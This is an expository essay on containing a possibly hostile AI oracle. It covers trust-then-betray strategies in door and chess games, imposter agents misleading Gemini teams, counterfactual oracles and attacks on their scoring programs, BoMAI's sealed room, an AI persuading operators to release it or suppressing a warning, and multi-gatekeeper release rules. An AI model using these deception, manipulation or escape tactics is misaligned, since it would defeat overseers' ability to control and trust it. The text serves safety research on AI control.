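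The phrase "could answer" is also vague, since people might answer almost any scientific question given a few centuries. Experts who interpret the rule that loosely will approve questions whose answers nobody can check in time, but a strict interpretation will rule out most of what the operators want to know.

### How good answers wear down the rules

The people who enforce the rule about safe questions can also relax it. A laboratory might begin by asking which of two cures to test. After twenty good answers, someone suggests having the oracle rank ten cures instead of naming one. Later, someone asks the oracle whether they have missed a candidate. No single step looks reckless, and each follows a longer record of success than the one before. Commercial pressure would also encourage people to relax the rule.

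Even asking the oracle to rank the ten cures risks more than it gains. An honest oracle puts the right cure first, so the other nine places add nothing. A hostile oracle puts the right cure last, and a scientist who works down the whole list loses 27 years instead of 15. The scientist could discard the list as soon as the first cure fails, but honest oracles presumably make mistakes too, and after twenty successes the scientist would naturally forgive one.

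Those successes are evidence against hostility only to the extent that a hostile oracle would have answered differently. Suppose the operators start by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the oracle is hostile. If a hostile oracle would lie about one question in five, twenty correct answers in a row reduce that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would lie only when the stakes were high enough, the chance remains 50 per cent even after a thousand correct answers to low-stakes questions.

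In a workshop version of their paper, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) added a game that shows when trusting an oracle is justified. There are many doors, with a great prize behind one, a small prize behind another and nothing behind the rest. A player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle suggests a door each time. As long as the chance that the oracle is friendly isn't too low, a friendly one will first suggest the door with the great prize. A player who finds that prize can trust the second suggestion, because a hostile oracle would never give away the great prize just to mislead the player about the small one.

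In a variant of this game, one of the doors hides a trap that springs only if the player opens that door second, and the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will give up the great prize to be believed on the next turn, and it can copy anything a friendly oracle might do to prove itself.

A good answer is evidence of honesty only if a hostile oracle would have lost more by giving it than it could gain from being trusted afterwards. But cautious operators are likely to start with small questions, where the oracle gives up little by being truthful, and use the results to justify asking bigger ones.

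An experiment with people shows how this can go wrong even when nobody relaxes any rules. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with the help of an AI that could only propose answers. After discussing each proposal, the team divided points among its members and the AI, and scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For ten rounds the AI was correct 75 per cent of the time. In the other fifteen it tried to harm the team, choosing whether to answer each round correctly based on how much trust it expected to lose.

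One version of the hostile AI used a small neural network to predict trust, and it significantly lowered the average score of its 13 teams. Another version used a simpler psychological model against the other 12 teams, and its effect could have been due to chance. The teams learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm. They also saw the correct answer after every round, which is better feedback than a scientist gets from a three-year trial.

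Testing the oracle for tricks may make matters worse by leading people to trust it too much. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports a study of 254 users in which trust in an AI rose after a user had tried and failed to break it. Some increase is reasonable, but failed attacks are evidence only about the kinds of attack that people thought of, and an AI far cleverer than its testers would be most dangerous in ways they had not considered.

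Erosion of the rule matters less if the box is temporary. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing an AI while people look for something more robust, and a team may well keep a strict rule for six months that it would not keep for ten years. They also worry that a researcher who runs into a limitation will break something critical to security to get around it. Researchers would often have reason to do this under a protocol that rules out nearly every interesting question.

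### A chess player with a doubtful adviser

The door games assume players who can't judge the advice, but real operators can judge some of it. Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and colleagues wanted to find out how much this ability helps. They chose chess because machines already play it far better than people.

In the proposed test, a player faces an opponent of equal strength and receives advice from an oracle much stronger than either. The oracle may be friendly and want the player to win, or hostile and want the player to lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which one is giving the advice. A hostile oracle is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player can benefit only by telling good suggestions from bad.

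The test needs AI players at first, because training would take millions of games. Miller and colleagues would train the player and both kinds of oracle together, using the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The opponent would train separately and never learn that oracles exist, so it wouldn't adapt to them, much as nature doesn't adapt when people ask an oracle about diseases. Humans could replace the AI players once the oracles were good enough.

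The main result would be the probability of an oracle being friendly below which players do best to ignore its advice. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40 per cent worse news than one of 20 per cent. The experimenters could then vary whether the oracle sends one move, several moves or moves with reasons, to see whether longer messages help the player or a lying oracle. They could also let players ask questions and measure how much the answers help. If the best players followed only advice they understood, comprehensibility might also be the key to handling more powerful oracles.

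The player could choose a move before hearing the oracle's advice, then either keep it or switch to a move the oracle suggests. This comes close to Yampolskiy's rule, because the player always answers the question alone first. It also shows whether the oracle has any influence, but may not capture all of it. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, gave players of the negotiation game Diplomacy advice from CICERO, an AI that plays it at a superhuman level. The advice helped novices, and sometimes just reading it helped even when they didn't follow it. Hostile advice can therefore presumably harm people even when they reject it.

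The hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. If the player sees through one of them in time, the oracle loses its influence for the rest of the game. If it builds trust with too many strong moves, the player may reach a position they can win without further help. The best move sometimes looks absurd to a human, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker one that the player will believe in.

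Miller and colleagues warn that developers who outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a powerful general one. That seems right. The test is more informative if the players fail, because people who can't benefit from an adviser they can't fully trust in a game with fixed rules and a clear result are unlikely to do better in medical research.

### The games on LessWrong

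Members of LessWrong tried something similar in 2023, with people as the advisers. Yudkowsky had suggested the test, and a member called Zane organised it. A weak player plays a stronger opponent, helped by three expert advisers. One is honest, and the other two secretly try to make the player lose. The advisers can explain their suggestions and argue with each other.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale and the advisers at 1500 to 1600, a gap at which the stronger side wins nearly every time. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser, and aphyer and Adam were the liars. They talked in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

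Alex won, but then named the wrong adviser as honest, putting 70 per cent on aphyer. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. Aphyer had planned to be helpful for most of the game and betray Alex late, but ran out of time when the program played worse than expected. Aphyer did invent a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of what looked like an excellent move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved Alex from a possible disaster. Suspicion also led Alex to turn down a strong sacrifice that Zane recommended, because it looked too much like a trick.

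The skill gap between player and advisers was wider in the second game. Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1900 on a popular chess site and played a weaker version of the same program. He lost. Short of time, he took a rook on the advice of a liar called Blake, while the honest adviser, Conor, insisted that it was a horrible blunder. Max lost his queen on the next move. Afterwards he was sure that Blake had been lying, but he had not realised that there were two liars. He had also struggled with chess notation.

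Zane organised only two games, too few to establish a success rate. But they show that spotting the liar and making good decisions are separate skills, since Alex won while trusting a liar and Max lost even though he could identify one by the end. Alex judged the advice rather than the adviser, which is what a safe question is supposed to let people do. Max's game suggests how this method fails as the gap between player and advisers grows. His advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they fell back on general principles. Conor then found it harder to show that his advice was better than the liars'.

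*Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a laboratory study of how untrustworthy AI gains people's trust. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the study found that a confident but untrustworthy chess adviser could trick people into deferring to it even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one.

### What a few moves are worth

Later work with chess programs gives some idea of how much a very small amount of advice can influence an outcome. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied cheating by matching two equally weak programs and letting a champion-strength helper choose a few moves for White. With a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, White's average score was about 0.51 without help, 0.71 with one well-timed move and 0.82 with two. When the helper intervened at random moments, even five moves raised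 the score only to 0.585.

The power of Keren's helper came mostly from choosing when to speak. In Yampolskiy's protocol, people decide what to ask and when, which should protect them from a hostile oracle but also deprives them of much of what a friendly one could offer. They would do better than random timing if they could recognise the moments that matter, but Keren's helper needed a strong chess engine to find those moments.

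A comment under Zane's post suggested automating the games with language models. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, ran an experiment of this kind, in which AI agents both gave the advice and made the decisions. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played against the chess engine Stockfish at reduced strength, discussing each move and voting on it. Stockfish also supplied the four candidate moves they chose from, which ranged from the best to a bad one. An imposter among them could therefore argue for a bad option but could not add one.

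The results are median scores over 20 games in each setting, in hundredths of a pawn. A positive score means the team finished ahead. An agent playing alone scored 0.

| Setting | No warning | Agents warned that one may be an imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One imposter, early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| One imposter, strongest strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

The strongest imposter turned a clear advantage into a losing position, although the team still picked the best of the four moves 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent without an imposter. A few worse choices from an approved list were enough, because each bad move leaves a worse position for the next one. The scientist with two cures doesn't face this problem, because trying the dud first wastes three years but doesn't make the working cure less effective. Experts who vet questions for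 an oracle should therefore ask whether a wrong answer would make later mistakes more harmful.

Warning the agents worked well against imposters but did harm when there were none. Honest agents accused one another, and some suspected themselves. On these medians, the warning helps on balance if the chance of a strong imposter is above about one in four. This figure is rough, because warned teams did better with the strongest imposter than with none, probably due to the small number of games. A separate detector that silently expelled suspects did better than any warning, with a median of +262 against the strongest strategies, though in that setting the same agent stayed the imposter for the whole game.

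These agents may not react to a warning as people would, and the imposter was no better at chess than the agents it misled. An oracle much stronger than its users would be better at identifying which of the four moves did the most harm.

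## Oracles that gain nothing by persuading

A permitted list or a rule about safe questions limits what a hostile oracle can do but doesn't make it less hostile. Other designs let the oracle write answers of any length and try to remove its reason to manipulate people by making its reward independent of what they do after reading the answers.

Even an innocent goal such as accuracy can give an oracle a reason to influence people. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts. If the oracle gives outcome A an 80 per cent chance, people react in a way that makes the chance 80 per cent, and a forecast of 30 per cent would likewise make itself correct. The 80 per cent forecast earns a better average score because the outcome is easier to guess, so an oracle that maximizes its score will choose it and thereby make A likely. Such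 an oracle gains whenever the world becomes more predictable, and Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

Better scoring solves only part of the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes/no questions under which a forecaster scores best by reporting something close to its real belief. But an honest forecast can still change the outcome if people read it.

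### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle alongside their low-bandwidth one. They began with an oracle whose operators always switch it off before anyone reads its answer. It has no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to tell them anything useful. The counterfactual oracle fixes this by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

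Suppose the operators want to know F, the price of a company's shares in three months. The oracle writes down an answer, o, and a random device determines what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, there is an erasure event, in which the answer goes to an automatic scoring program and no person ever sees it. The program waits three months, looks up the price in a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

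The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure event E occurs and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of F. Negative squared error is one such rule. If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the best answer is the expected value, 15, which misses by 5 either way, for a squared error of 25. An answer of 10 is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, for an average squared error of 50.

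Because the reward is zero without an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(erasure) × E(S(F, o) | erasure),

where E( ) stands for an expected value. The oracle can't change the probability of an erasure, so it does best by maximizing the other factor. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is o = E(F | erasure), the expected price given that nobody reads the forecast. An unread forecast can't move the price, so E(F | erasure, o) equals E(F | erasure) for every possible o. There is therefore only one correct forecast, and the oracle can't profit by choosing among several self-fulfilling ones.

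The same reasoning applies to an answer that would persuade the operators to release the oracle. If people read the answer, the oracle has already received a reward of zero. If an erasure occurs, nobody reads it, and the scoring program marks it as a very bad forecast of a share price. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches this conclusion by drawing two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. No causal path leads to the reward from the world where people read the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

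The oracle can answer many questions at once, with a reward that adds up the separate scores. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the method also works for a program that has no reward function and only predicts the next item in a sequence.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the oracle publicly forecast 6. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units and learned only from the erased episodes.

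Its error fell to zero in those episodes but stayed above zero on the published forecasts, because it still predicted what each company would have earned if no forecast had been published. Under the formula, every published forecast is too low by 30 per cent of the forecast's value, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

An oracle trained on published forecasts would have looked much more accurate. For the same company, it could forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would also have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy so that it gains nothing by influencing the outcome. The experiment shows that training only on hidden answers can produce the intended forecasts, but it doesn't test resistance to a persuader, because such a small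 network has no information about its readers.

### What the hidden answers cost

People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if they never saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where the best result is a prediction that people prevent from coming true. Such a forecast is less useful to a central bank that wants to know how markets will react to the forecast it publishes.

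Even when the oracle's answer is erased unread, the operators must also do whatever is needed to check it. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to run the trial after an erasure even though they have learned nothing from the oracle. Choosing among research projects takes a similar commitment. *Contest* suggests that after an erasure the operators fund two teams picked at random and compare them a year later. The oracle's task is to name the team most likely to beat a random rival in that comparison.

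The oracle can learn only from erased answers, because only those are scored. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand scored forecasts take 100,000 questions, and each score for a share-price forecast takes three months to arrive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the wait with an oracle whose erasures happen only in the imaginary world it uses for planning. It calculates the best answer for a world where nobody will read it, but in reality people read every answer. This is easy to arrange if developers can edit the planning model directly. Making a trained neural network unaware that people will read its forecasts is much harder, and Rubi and Johannes point out that the network might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

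After a real erasure, the operators still want an answer and might put the same question to a second oracle, but the first oracle may predict this. Suppose it is forecasting the company that would have earned 6 and predicts that the second oracle will announce 6. Its own best forecast is then 7.8, because people will read and react to the second oracle's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would obey, because operators could easily reword the question or split it into parts, often without noticing that they had broken the rule.

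In *Oracle paper*, a forum thread about the design, a reader asked why the oracle could not assume that all its future answers would also go unread. Armstrong replied that this would make it predict a very unlikely world full of frustrated users. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on repeated questions.

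Rarer erasures slow down learning and also reduce the average penalty for lying. A false answer lowers the oracle's score only if the scoring program receives it. If a scored lie loses one point, the average loss per lie is 0.01 points when one answer in a hundred stays hidden, and 0.001 when one in a thousand does. An oracle with no other goal will still tell the truth to avoid losing a thousandth of a point, but one with even a faint preference about the outside world may not.

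### Other oracles and other authors

A laboratory that follows every rule can still run into trouble if a competitor also has an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but accounts for people reading the other's.

If each oracle first considers a forecast of 6 for the company that would have earned 6, each must raise its own forecast to 7.8 to allow for the effect of the other's. Those forecasts in turn require a revision to 8.9, and the two approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to rule out. The laboratories could prevent this by hiding both answers on the same occasions, but they are competitors and would have to agree to do it.

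In the most ambitious proposals in *Contest*, the oracle produces text. One entrant wanted it to predict the best future posts on a forum for AI-safety research. Another suggested that, after an erasure, the operators should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict this message, which might contain anything from lottery numbers to scientific papers.

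The entrant also saw that if a hostile AI took over during the week after an erasure, it could write the message itself. The oracle would predict that message accurately, and whenever the forecast wasn't erased, people would read a text composed by a powerful persuader. The hostile AI would need to care about a world where the random device had come out differently, which is a strange but perhaps not impossible motive. If the operators also used oracles during that week, the message could come from further in the future, passed back one prediction at a time. The entrant accepted a partial remedy: after an erasure, the operators stop using oracles until the period covered by the erased forecast has ended.

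An oracle with no motive to persuade can still produce persuasive text if its job is to predict what somebody else will write. This is a serious weakness in a design that puts few limits on how much the oracle can output. A forecast of one share price carries far less risk, because a single number has hardly any room for a plea or a plan.

Long answers also endanger the scoring program, which alone processes the answer and determines the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the design's safety conditional on nobody being able to manipulate this program. A program that judges whether two essays are similar is more open to attack than one that subtracts one number from another, and the entrant who proposed predicting forum posts conceded that the oracle might write something that attacks the scoring program. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, another online discussion, a participant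 asks how anyone could make the scoring system and its container secure against a superintelligence. The operators can't inspect erased answers for attacks, because the design depends on nobody seeing those answers.

### A room with one door

A program can look up a share price, but it can't judge whether a research plan is promising. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which a person reads and scores the answers but can't act on them in the outside world until the scoring is over. "Myopic" means that the system tries to maximize its reward only for the current episode.

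The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the AI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it stays shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first ends the episode and enters a reward of zero for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it, which locks the door again.

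An AI that maximizes reward would ordinarily have a reason to seize power, because whoever controls the world can control the reward. But in the sealed room, the AI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode has ended. By then the AI has received all the reward it cares about, so it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to copy its software onto the internet or build a factory that suits its ends.

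### What the theorem proves

The AI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and Cohen and colleagues set out to prove that it eventually will. BoMAI considers a huge number of world models and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and uses it to plan for the highest reward. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. This happens more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from it.

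The paper first proves that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it calling on the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true model of the world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are among those the AI considers.

Accurate predictions alone do not make the AI safe. Its reward is stored in the computer's memory, and the AI might model that reward as either the number the operator typed or the number the memory finally holds. Both models fit its experience perfectly as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If the AI acts on the second, it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later breaks in and changes the stored number.

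The design favours the harmless theory by penalizing memory use. Each model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of working memory it may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β set to 1/2, a model that needs 20 more cells of memory than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. The models have unlimited memory between episodes, so a model can save memory during an episode by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and working out afterwards what happened there.

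Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem states that

lim β→0 P(from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

The theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one. The intuition for the second assumption is that tracking both the room and the outside world during an episode takes more memory than tracking the room alone.

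A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), offers some preliminary evidence for this, though it does not claim to settle the question. It identifies the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each of ten simulated tasks. Tasks described by more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a difficult walking task with 24. But an easier version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400. The networks had also learned to act in these environments rather than to model them.

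The theorem describes behavior in the limit, so it gives no date by which the AI will be safe and no value of β that is small enough. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the mentor can quickly teach the AI that opening the door ends its reward, long before the AI has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is reasonable for an AI that starts out ignorant, but much less so for one that was trained on most of the internet before it enters the room.

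Nobody can run BoMAI itself, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. A practical system could copy the room and the scoring rule, but its developers would need a new argument that the system had learned to ignore the outside world.

### Persuasion inside the room

The sealed room removes the reward for persuading people to do things outside, but the operator inside still enters the score. An AI that can persuade the operator to enter a 1 at every step gets the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it gains from being correct only as far as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. The operator can't leave to test a recommended drug before scoring the advice, so a persuasive wrong answer will often score as well as a right one.

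They regard this as a safe kind of failure, which people can correct by trial and error. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators will understand the problem better when they go back in. They can then ask for a new proposal and, in the next episode, for the best argument that it will fail, and each round should make them better at judging proposals.

That works only if the failures come to light and do no lasting damage. The operator leaves the room after perhaps several hours with a very capable persuader. Convincing the operator that the AI is kind, wise and unfairly confined might be a good way for it to obtain high rewards. An operator who still believes this after leaving may start campaigning for the AI's release. The AI wouldn't have planned that and would gain nothing from it, but people might still open the box.

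A superintelligence should be much less likely to cause harm by accident than on purpose. Most ways of winning over one person probably don't make that person both willing and able to cause a disaster. But trial and error could raise the risk. Each time the operators block one form of manipulation, the AI has a reason to look for another, so the operators will be exposed to the side effects of many kinds of extreme persuasion. A second person who watched the operator but never saw the screen could end the episode at the first sign of trouble.

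The AI doesn't care about the outside world, so it might also demand a high reward from the operator and threaten to cause damage otherwise. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can carry out such a threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This answer is strong if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to discard everything learned in that session, but weaker if the AI has already given advice that looks harmless and that the operator badly wants to use.

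Giving the AI zero reward once the door opens can also distort its answers. Suppose the operator describes an experiment running next door, and the AI realises that it will explode within ten minutes. A warning would make the operator open the door and end the AI's reward, so the AI does better to say that all is well, even if it doesn't care about the explosion. The operators could reduce the problem by guaranteeing full reward for the remaining steps after a justified warning, but the AI would then gain by inventing convincing emergencies.

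### Would training produce these motives?

Both designs assume that the AI maximizes the reward its designers wrote down. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, one reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same plea for release. Someone would eventually read the plea and let the oracle out, so a patient oracle would succeed however often erasures happened. The reader asked whether the design simply assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward function and can, in theory, make it care only about the current episode.

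His answer is sound for a program that searches for actions using a goal its developers wrote into it. It is much less convincing for a neural network, because developers can't write a goal into one. They adjust millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well, and, as with low-bandwidth oracles, good scores don't show which goal produced them. One commenter under *Contest* expected most trained systems with goals of their own to care about more than the hidden cases. The commenter also noted that the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its scores, does not distinguish between an AI that wants reward in one episode and one that wants it across many.

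Rubi and Johannes are somewhat more hopeful. They think training on past data will more likely than not produce an oracle that treats each question separately, at least if its answers never affect which questions come next. Simplicity may also favour honesty, because any good forecaster has to work out the probabilities, and just reporting them takes less calculation than also working out how the report will change the score. But nothing in the training pushes towards this result, and they know of no way to guarantee it or to test for it with current methods.

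Making an oracle care about only one question at a time may not be enough either. An oracle might reason that its copies think as it does, so if it slants its answer to make the world more predictable, they will too. Each copy would then gain from the others' slanted answers, even though each cares only about its own question. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that ignore such reasoning. They add that an oracle that does reason this way could behave impeccably in training, where it has no opportunity to benefit.

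*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid giving the AI a stake in anything. Developers would train a predictor on a fixed collection of data and never let the consequences of its published predictions affect that training. They could not even choose between two saved versions by checking which had done better in use. The data would separate facts from reports, so a statement that somebody wants power would count as evidence about that person, not as an example to imitate.

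Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound resembles the one for low-bandwidth oracles and, like it, depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for underestimating harm in this way.

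The difficulty is that goals might help a system predict well. If a planner with its own aims is a compact way to achieve low error, such systems may not be rare among good predictors, and training could favour them without rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to distort its predictions repeatedly, which would show up as error. They also propose requiring the system to explain its reasoning in statements that people can check, though they accept that some of its beliefs may never appear in words.

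This reply is stronger against an escape plan than against steering people through answers. The theorem covers only harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance, which usually require many coordinated errors or a few very large ones. A slight bias towards one of five good drugs might need only a single small error, which the theorem doesn't cover.

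## Release decisions that need several people

The designs described so far limit what the AI can say or what it can gain by saying it. Operators can also divide the power to release the AI, so that persuading one gatekeeper is not enough. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of n named people to agree before anyone releases the AI. For example, any three of five gatekeepers can approve a release under a 3-of-5 rule, while a 5-of-5 rule lets any one of them block it.

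In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) begins a list of protections against social manipulation with the rule that no single person should have the authority to release the AI and that only a group should discuss what it says. Turchin models containment on nuclear power plants, which have several operators because any one of them could make a mistake, and also compares it to airliners. Pilots typically make several mistakes an hour, but the second pilot and other layers of protection catch them, so accidents happen only about once in a million flights.

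Most of the other items on the list support this rule. A supervisor should watch each operator, as flight controllers on the ground watch pilots. The AI should learn nothing personal about the operators, and built-in delays should give them time to think before they act on a message. They should follow written procedures and carry no unauthorised disks in or out. Any attempt to manipulate someone into opening the box should trigger a shutdown. Turchin would also have software monitor the operators' behaviour. He admits that high-security institutions already watch and threaten their staff, and that Edward Snowden still managed to leak secret American intelligence files in 2013.

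In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI is trying to get out, and Turchin thinks this should be enough reason to switch it off. An AI that hides its aim is harder to deal with. In the film *Ex Machina*, a man falls in love with an AI and gives it the access it needs to escape. If he had needed a colleague's approval to grant that access, a colleague who wasn't in love with the AI could have refused.

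A second approver protects less against a hostile AI than a second pilot does against ordinary mistakes. If each of two pilots overlooks a fault once in a hundred times, and their lapses are independent, both will overlook it once in ten thousand. A hostile AI would look for the faults that both approvers overlook.

### Keys that one person can't use

The simplest way to enforce a two-person rule is a door with two locks, with a different person holding each key. For larger groups, software can split one digital key into shares. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the two-person version, each gatekeeper receives one point on a straight line, and the key is the height where the line crosses the vertical axis.

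Suppose the line is y = 7 + 3x, so the secret is 7, and three gatekeepers hold the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. One alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If the rule needs k people, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that anyone with fewer than k points learns nothing about the secret, even an AI with unlimited computing power.

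This guarantee covers only the steps that need the key. Even if the key controls the only program that can copy the AI off its machine, a gatekeeper could go home and build a device from the AI's blueprint without the key. The guarantee also doesn't prevent k people from agreeing to a release.

In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against an officer who goes mad or changes sides, but not against someone who persuades the president. Only the president can order a launch, and both officers are supposed to obey a genuine order. Similarly, if five gatekeepers all obey one laboratory director, an AI needs to persuade only the director, so each gatekeeper needs the authority to refuse the director's orders.

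### Yudkowsky's five-inch fence

Yudkowsky thought extra gatekeepers would hardly matter. A LessWrong poll asked whether a superintelligent AI could escape from a box guarded by competent, organised people trained to resist persuasion. One commenter replied that security-minded people wouldn't call the arrangement in the AI-box games competent. The commenter argued that people who believe an AI is dangerous and persuasive should at least have several people present at every conversation and release it only if a significant number agree, because a group of "mutually-suspicious humans" is much harder to convince than one person. Yudkowsky's experiment had tested a level of security that people really had proposed, so this wasn't a criticism of it.

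Yudkowsky answered that this was "making a five-inch fence half an inch higher". He had in mind an AI that understands a person as a mechanism made of brain areas. Such an AI would understand a committee the same way, as a mechanism with several copies of those parts acting on one another.

The commenter conceded that an AI like that would be dangerously likely to escape even from a competent box, and that using its advice would be extremely dangerous even if it stayed inside. But the commenter thought "half an inch" was wrong by several orders of magnitude.

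Another participant found the case for groups plausible but asked for evidence and listed reasons why a group might be *easier* to convince. The AI might be better at exploiting group dynamics than at persuading one stubborn person. Each extra person brings new weaknesses and makes the system more complicated, which usually means more vulnerabilities. If the most capable candidate would otherwise have done the job alone, each addition lowers the average ability. The AI could win over the weakest member and then use that person to argue with the others, pressure them or even attack them. Someone who can resist a computer may still give in to colleagues. Having everyone watch every conversation wouldn't entirely prevent this, because the AI could start a quarrel among the staff and exploit the distraction.

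The first commenter replied that the idea came from real security practice, which also includes vetting people carefully and removing from duty anyone who shows signs of being persuaded.

Many of the items on the list matter less if everyone has to agree to a release, because the AI must then persuade even the most resistant member. Suppose that member would yield one time in five alone. If the members don't influence each other, a unanimous group can't yield more often than that, however easily the others are persuaded. The case against groups therefore depends on how members affect each other, including whether they would take someone's key by force.

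### What each extra person is worth

The height that extra people add to the fence depends on how good the persuader is. Suppose each gatekeeper yields with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of n yield is the sum, for i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If everyone must agree, the chance is simply p^n. The table gives the chance of release with five gatekeepers.

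| Chance that each person yields | Any one can release | Three must agree | Four must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 34% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

On these assumptions, Yudkowsky and the commenter can both be right, but about AIs that differ in persuasiveness. If an AI can persuade one person in ten, requiring all five gatekeepers to agree makes release ten thousand times less likely than with a single gatekeeper. If each person yields 60 per cent of the time, unanimity cuts the risk to about 8 per cent, but if each yields 99 per cent of the time, the risk only falls to 95 per cent. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent or less, the operators would need 10 gatekeepers against the 60 per cent persuader and 459 against the 99 per cent one.

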